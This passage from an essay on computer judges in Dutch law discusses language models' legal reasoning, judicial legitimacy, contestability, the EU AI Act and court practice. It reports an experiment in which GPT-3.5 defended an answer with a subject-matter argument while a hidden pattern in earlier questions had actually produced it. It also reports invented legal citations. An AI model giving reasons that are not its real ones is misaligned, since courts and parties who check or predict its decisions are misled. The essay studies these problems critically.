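Language models challenge the objection more directly because they produce arguments along with outcomes. In his 2024 lecture, Prakken accepts that ChatGPT can argue about law but finds mixed evidence on whether it can do so as well as a good lawyer. GPT-4 passed a simulated American bar exam in 2023, and ChatGPT passed four American law school exams with low grades but failed the Brazilian and Portuguese bar exams. Dahl and colleagues found invented legal information in 69% of GPT-3.5's answers, and Magesh and colleagues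 found it in 43% of GPT-4's. Commercial products that first search a legal database still invented information in 17 to 33% of answers. When Prakken asked ChatGPT who had supervised his doctorate, it wrongly named Jaap van den Herik.

He is more troubled by an experiment in which a model gave reasons that were not its real ones. Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 a series of multiple-choice questions to which the right answer was always A. It then tended to pick A even when B was correct. The pattern in the earlier answers had produced this choice, but the model defended it with an argument about the subject of the question.

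How serious this is depends on the purpose of a court's reasons. An appeal court examines whether the written reasons support the ruling, not what went through the judge's mind. Human judges, too, may reach a conclusion first and find the arguments afterwards. Bex and Prakken had advised judges to assess only the content of a program's explanation and to ignore the fact that it came with a prediction, much as they would read a law journal. By that standard, a sound argument is no worse for coming from a language model. But people also use a court's reasons to predict how it will decide the next case. If the stated reason did not produce the outcome, it is a poor guide to what the model will do next time.

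Language models thus undermine the claim that programs trained on data cannot give legal reasons. Those reasons may still be unreliable, but better models can reduce this doubt. Prakken advises against using generative AI where serious interests are at stake, but only until sound research shows that it is reliable enough. His figures come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and products of the same period. Much stronger models have since appeared, so his figures are a poor guide to what language models can do in 2026.

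His criticism of the tests has held up better. An exam grade measures the quality of an argument only indirectly, and a model's training data may have included the questions and answers. Volokh's proposal to have experts grade opinions without knowing who wrote them would come closer to testing a judge's work.

In 2024 a Dutch judge in Gelderland, without waiting for such research, estimated the average life of solar panels "partly with the help of ChatGPT". This was a question of fact, and Bex and Prakken do not object in principle to programs that advise on facts as an expert witness would, provided the court knows enough about how well the program works. A general chatbot that sometimes invents its answers does not easily meet that condition.

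Prakken prefers to combine the older knowledge systems with language models. A language model would translate a person's story into formal terms, a knowledge system would build and weigh the legal arguments, and the language model would turn the result back into ordinary language. Floris Bex and his team have built something close to this for the Dutch police, who receive tens of thousands of reports of online fraud a year. Their program uses older language technology than ChatGPT's to extract the facts from what a citizen types. It then weighs arguments for fraud, such as a product that never arrived, against arguments that there was none, such as a shop's well-known quality mark, and advises whether to file a report. The program can accept the citizen's story because the police check the facts afterwards, whereas a judge has to decide which facts to believe.

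## Whether computers should judge if they can

In an essay for Van den Herik's sixtieth birthday in 2007, Schmidt assumed for the sake of argument that computers consistently judge better than people, and asked whether they ought to judge. He began by asking why human judges ought to judge, a question he had never heard in more than 35 years among lawyers. The justification for having human judges also shows what a computer would have to provide.

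He borrowed his answer from the economist Ronald Coase, who explained in 1937 why firms exist: organising work inside a firm can cost less than arranging every transaction on the market. Schmidt generalises this to all organisations, which he considers legitimate as long as they return more value than people put into them. In simplified notation:

AL = f(R) − g(I)

R stands for the values an organisation returns and I for the values people invest, and f and g add up values of different kinds. The organisation loses its overall legitimacy (AL) when the result falls below zero. People invest taxes and some of their freedom in courts, and receive security and restraint in the use of power. Schmidt draws up the same balance separately for the organisation's leaders, its staff and the public, since courts could return more than people invest overall but still return less than one of these groups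 invests. An argument against computer judges succeeds if it shows that replacing human judges must make one of the four balances negative.

### The arguments Schmidt rejects

Schmidt tests four arguments. He dismisses the first, that present law requires human judges, because legislatures can change the law.

The second objection is that computers have no morality and so cannot guard the morality of the legal system. Schmidt answers with ten conditions for a minimally decent legal system, eight from the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and two of his own. Five of them concern judges. He expects computers to do better than people on three of these, which come down to following the rules and applying them consistently. The fourth is the separation of powers, which requires that the legislature can change how the computer decides. He thinks software or specialised officials could make this possible.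 The fifth is feedback between courts and citizens. Some people say this takes empathy, but Schmidt replies that a badly reasoned ruling is poor feedback whether or not the judge shows empathy.

The third argument is that courts weigh values that have no common unit, such as freedom and security, and that a program cannot weigh values without one. Schmidt answers that a computer assumed to judge better than people must have a way to do this. That is a fair answer in an essay about what would follow if computers judged better, but it gives no reason to expect that they will.

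The last argument, a philosophical one, is that what ought to be does not follow from what is, so a computer that starts from facts can never arrive at a verdict. Schmidt points out that this would disqualify human judges too, and that judges hardly ever derive their rulings in that strict sense.

Van den Herik concludes that he has found no compelling argument against computer judges, but adds that this is not conclusive because others may find better arguments. He recommends that computers ought to judge in predictable areas of law "as of now". He reasons that where courts work well and their rulings are predictable, a ruling that departs from the pattern is probably bad. But such a ruling may also come from a judge who noticed something unusual about the person in court.

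### Ethics and the human measure

Van den Herik leaves the decision about computer judges to society and government, and he told Rijcken that empirical evidence will show the best way for society. Evidence can show how often computers and human judges make mistakes, but not how many extra mistakes people should accept to keep a human judge.

Van den Herik calls ethics the research challenge of the future, mainly because it depends on culture. He says that more than 170 definitions of ethics exist, and that nothing is objectively right or wrong, for people or for computers. He proposes turning each legal system into a formal system with added conditions that express the human measure. This could handle differences between countries, since a Dutch program would apply Dutch law. It helps less with disagreement within a country, where two judges may read the same norm differently and the program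 has to adopt somebody's reading. He suggests no research beyond the search for human measures.

Van den Herik defines the human measure as taking individual circumstances into account within the law, which does not require a human being. Sander Dekker, then the Dutch minister for legal protection, used the term more broadly in a letter to the Senate about AI in the administration of justice, *Brief van de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2018). He included tailored decisions in difficult cases, people's wish to be heard, and the moral side of punishment, which calls offenders to account. A program that weighed every circumstance correctly would meet Van den Herik's definition but might not meet Dekker's.

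### Circumstances, emotions and bias

Rijcken objected that individual circumstances do not form a fixed list, and asked how a computer could learn to handle each one. Van den Herik replied that neither humans nor machines can learn every case in advance. Both will miss some circumstances, but he assumes that the approximations will be good enough.

This reply answers anyone who demands completeness, since no human judge could provide it either. It doesn't show that a computer would recognise an important circumstance that nobody told it to look for. For example, the benefits system that only counted how many days late an application was could not take a child's illness into account. Van den Herik accepted that a program with predefined characteristics would lose information, and trusted researchers to solve this within his eighty years. That part of his reply only postpones the problem.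 Language models have since made the fixed list of characteristics less of an obstacle because they can read a person's own account, but they still have to judge which details matter.

He expects computers to be able to understand emotions, and says only time can tell whether society will accept this. But Rijcken had also asked about judges who adjust their speech and body language to the suspect. A computer could recognise that someone is frightened and still leave that person feeling unheard. In his letter, Dekker wrote that people's acceptance of a ruling depends at least as much on how the court treats them as on whether they win. If so, Schmidt was too quick to rank empathy below good reasons, because how courts treat people would count in his own weighing of what is good for the public. Researchers could test whether people can feel heard by a machine. Dekker noted in 2018 that there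 was hardly any experience with it.

Van den Herik has least to say about bias. When Rijcken asked how to keep a program from learning the prejudices of past judges, he called it a vital question and said that research into it deserved enough energy and money. That concedes the objection. He had known of the problem for some time, because it was among the five dangers of machine learning in his 2018 eLaw paper for parliament:

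- Programs that adapt automatically may start to behave reprehensibly.
- They may develop aggressive strategies that turn against people.
- A program that reasons from past cases may take over their prejudices. He thought the result could be racism in America and sexism in the Netherlands, because the program would keep applying the same rules and so confirm the unequal treatment of men and women.
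- The law may not settle the rights and duties of software agents, such as self-driving cars.
- Cultural differences may cause ethical problems.

He mainly recommended a state commission that would include young people and experts, because two pages and a few hours of attention were not enough.

Human judges are biased too. Schmidt recounts that American legislators restricted judges' freedom in sentencing in the 1980s, after statistics showed that judges consistently discriminated against Black defendants. A program is easier to check in one respect, because a researcher can submit the same file twice and change only the defendant's sex. But this check can miss bias that comes from other details in the file. Kool, Van der Kraats and colleagues (2024), in *Recht en tech*, an issue of a journal for the Dutch judiciary, include a warning from the lawyer Tina van der Linden that in risk profiles,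 part-time work can stand in for sex and a postcode for ethnicity. A biased program could also do more damage than a biased judge, because it would repeat its mistake in every court that used it.

### A euthanasia model and a private court

Two doctoral projects showed Van den Herik how much depends on acceptance. In the first, a 2005 thesis, Fred Hamburg wanted to know whether a knowledge system could in principle hold every consideration about "quality of life" that comes up in euthanasia decisions for adults. Van den Herik recalls that he first asked friends whether he should supervise the project, beginning with the ethicist Heleen Dupuis, who became one of the supervisors.

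Hamburg presented his model as support for such decisions, but some of his proposals gave decisions by computers an important role. Van den Herik's main question was how far society had come in accepting that role. To find out, the supervisors and Hamburg held a symposium the day before the thesis defence. The speakers were the Catholic bishop Wim Eijk, the Christian politician André Rouvoet and the ethicist James Kennedy. Van den Herik remembers mutual respect and compliments for Hamburg, but does not report that anyone changed their mind. He also does not mention a trial of the model with doctors, so public reluctance may not have been the only obstacle.

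The other project concerned e-Court, a private online court in the Netherlands. Henriëtte Nakad began her doctorate on it in Utrecht, where the law faculty argued heatedly over whether anyone could do a doctorate on the idea. Van den Herik proposed moving the project to Leiden, with himself and Gerard Meijer as supervisors. He expected this to end the trouble, but the dispute continued in Leiden. He said the discussion had become social rather than academic or technological, and was about whether "we" want this or not. People pressed the Leiden dean, Joanne van der Leun, who thanked them for their advice and said she would decide for herself. Van den Herik's last advice to Nakad was to take "eCourt" out of the title. She received her doctorate in October 2018 for *De Notaris en Private Rechtspraak* ("The notary and private adjudication").

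The dispute shows how strongly lawyers can resist a new kind of court. It is weaker evidence of resistance to computer judges, because people may object to a private company settling disputes whether a person or a program writes the decisions.

A third Leiden story comes from the law professor Wim Voermans, whose essay "Computers kunnen er niks van!" (roughly, "Computers are useless at it!") appeared in *Het binnenste buiten* (Mommers, Franken and colleagues, 2010). The essay is about software that helps officials draft legislation. It mentions Van den Herik's 1991 lecture once, among books that Voermans found good for discussion but not much help. His own program, LEDA, worked when his team showed it to the Ministry of Justice in 1994, but only a stripped-down version survived. He suspects that changing computer systems and the ministry's office culture both played a part, and recalls a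 director who tried to move the cursor by waving the mouse in the air. The essay shows that a working program can fail to win over the people meant to use it, though it is not an argument against computer judges.

### What lawyers want to keep

Mireille Hildebrandt, a professor of law and technology in Brussels and Nijmegen, raises an objection that greater accuracy would not remove. In *Computationeel tegenspel* ("computational counterplay"), Hildebrandt (2020) argues that the rule of law requires both that people can predict how the law applies and that they can contest it. Laws are written in ordinary language, so a party can always propose another reading, and the court has to address it before deciding what the law means. Van den Herik counted this openness to interpretation, known as open texture, among the obstacles for a computer judge, whereas Hildebrandt argues that it makes contradiction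 possible.

When software applies the law, its makers interpret the law by choosing variables and labels. Lawyers and citizens may never see those choices. Hildebrandt therefore wants designers to build in a way to challenge the software's decisions. People should know that a program was involved, and be able to dispute both how it classified them and the legal consequences. They should easily find a button for objecting, and a competent person should handle the objection. She cites a February 2020 judgment against SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting benefit and tax fraud. The court in The Hague found that the system violated the right to privacy, partly because people could neither see how it worked nor contest the results.

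Hildebrandt does not discuss Van den Herik, but her argument points to a gap in his test. Three months of flawless advice may convince the judge who receives it, but the losing party still has no way to contest it. Her argument does not exclude every computer judge. She says a human judge's bad mood or private motives are irrelevant as long as the law supports the ruling. A program could meet that standard if its legal reasons held up and an independent court could overturn its rulings. This would be harder in the highest court, because nobody can appeal its rulings. If the same program also decided cases there, its interpretation of the law would become final everywhere.

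Dekker had also considered the lack of appeal against a final ruling. In his letter for the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, he cited Van den Herik's 1991 lecture and Prakken's 2018 article as opposite views on whether computers could ever judge. He did not choose between them, but wrote that even if computers became able to judge, the question would remain how far, and on what conditions, people wanted them to.

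He proposed several criteria. A ruling must still state its grounds, as the Dutch constitution requires, and a statistical analysis of earlier rulings is not sufficient grounds. There must be room for debate in court, because many cases have no single correct answer and judges partly make the law by arguing about it. It also matters whether the people concerned accept decisions that courts reach with AI. For now, he wanted people and machines to work as a team, with small experiments outside real cases. In one project, the district court of East Brabant was developing a system to find the ten cases most similar to the one at hand, starting with minor traffic offences. Schmidt had used such offences as an example of how mass litigation pushes the law towards computer judges, but this program would only assist the judge.

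### The case for less tailoring

The columnist Jaspers rejects the argument about individual circumstances. He would like judgments to be less tailored to them, because he thinks human judges interpret the law arbitrarily and pick mitigating circumstances to suit themselves. He sees little result from Van den Herik's forecast so far and admits that a proposal for computer judges would now meet massive opposition, but he expects resistance to fade by about 2035.

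He gives no figures on how inconsistent judges are, but the complaint is an old one. The two drivers in Leijten's 1989 article, whose nearly identical cases ended very differently, would support it. A computer could treat them alike, but that is an advantage only if the standard it applies to both is a good one.

Jaspers would first run the computer alongside human judges. He would also ask a panel of lawyers and lay people to tell its verdicts from the judges', though a verdict can pass for a judge's and still be wrong. In his most practical proposal, several independent AI systems decide each case and a human steps in when they disagree. This would catch errors that only some of the systems make. If all the systems had learned from the same rulings, however, they might share a prejudice and agree on the wrong answer.

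### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates the use of AI in courts but does not forbid computer judges outright. It classes AI systems as high-risk if courts are to use them to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Their developers must manage risks, document how the systems work and make human oversight possible. Purely administrative tools, such as programs that remove names from rulings, fall outside this category. In the recitals, which explain the Act but are not binding, the legislators added that AI may support judges but that a human must still make the final decision.

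Courts and developers have more time than they expected to meet the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and delayed them, The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for courts and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

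European judges have taken a firmer position. Marc de Werd, a criminal judge at the Amsterdam court of appeal, represents the Dutch judiciary on the Consultative Council of European Judges, an advisory body of the Council of Europe. In *Presentation for AlgoSoc International conference*, De Werd (2025) explains the judges' council's Opinion 26 of 2023, which holds that judges must make the decisions and that technology must respect their autonomy. The judges' council also fears that judges who rely on AI will lose their own skill in weighing arguments. In its AI strategy of January 2025, the Dutch judiciary expresses high hopes for AI in judicial work but demands strong safeguards. De Werd welcomes AI that summarises files or supplies counterarguments, and mentions no level of performance at which it should take over. On this view, a program that passed Van den Herik's test would still only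 assist judges.

When De Werd spoke in April 2025, the judiciary strongly discouraged its staff from using ChatGPT because it did not yet meet the AI Act's requirements, but judges and staff still opened it 3,000 to 4,000 times a month on official devices. In March, the Rotterdam district court had experimented with AI to help draft the reasons for a sentence in a criminal judgment. Nobody had taken action over this experiment, or over the judge who used ChatGPT to estimate the life of solar panels. In Portugal, by contrast, the judicial council was investigating a Lisbon appeal ruling in which AI may have led the court to cite laws and precedents that do not exist. Because the AI Act's high-risk duties now do not apply until December 2027, the limits on such experiments depend more on the courts' own policies.
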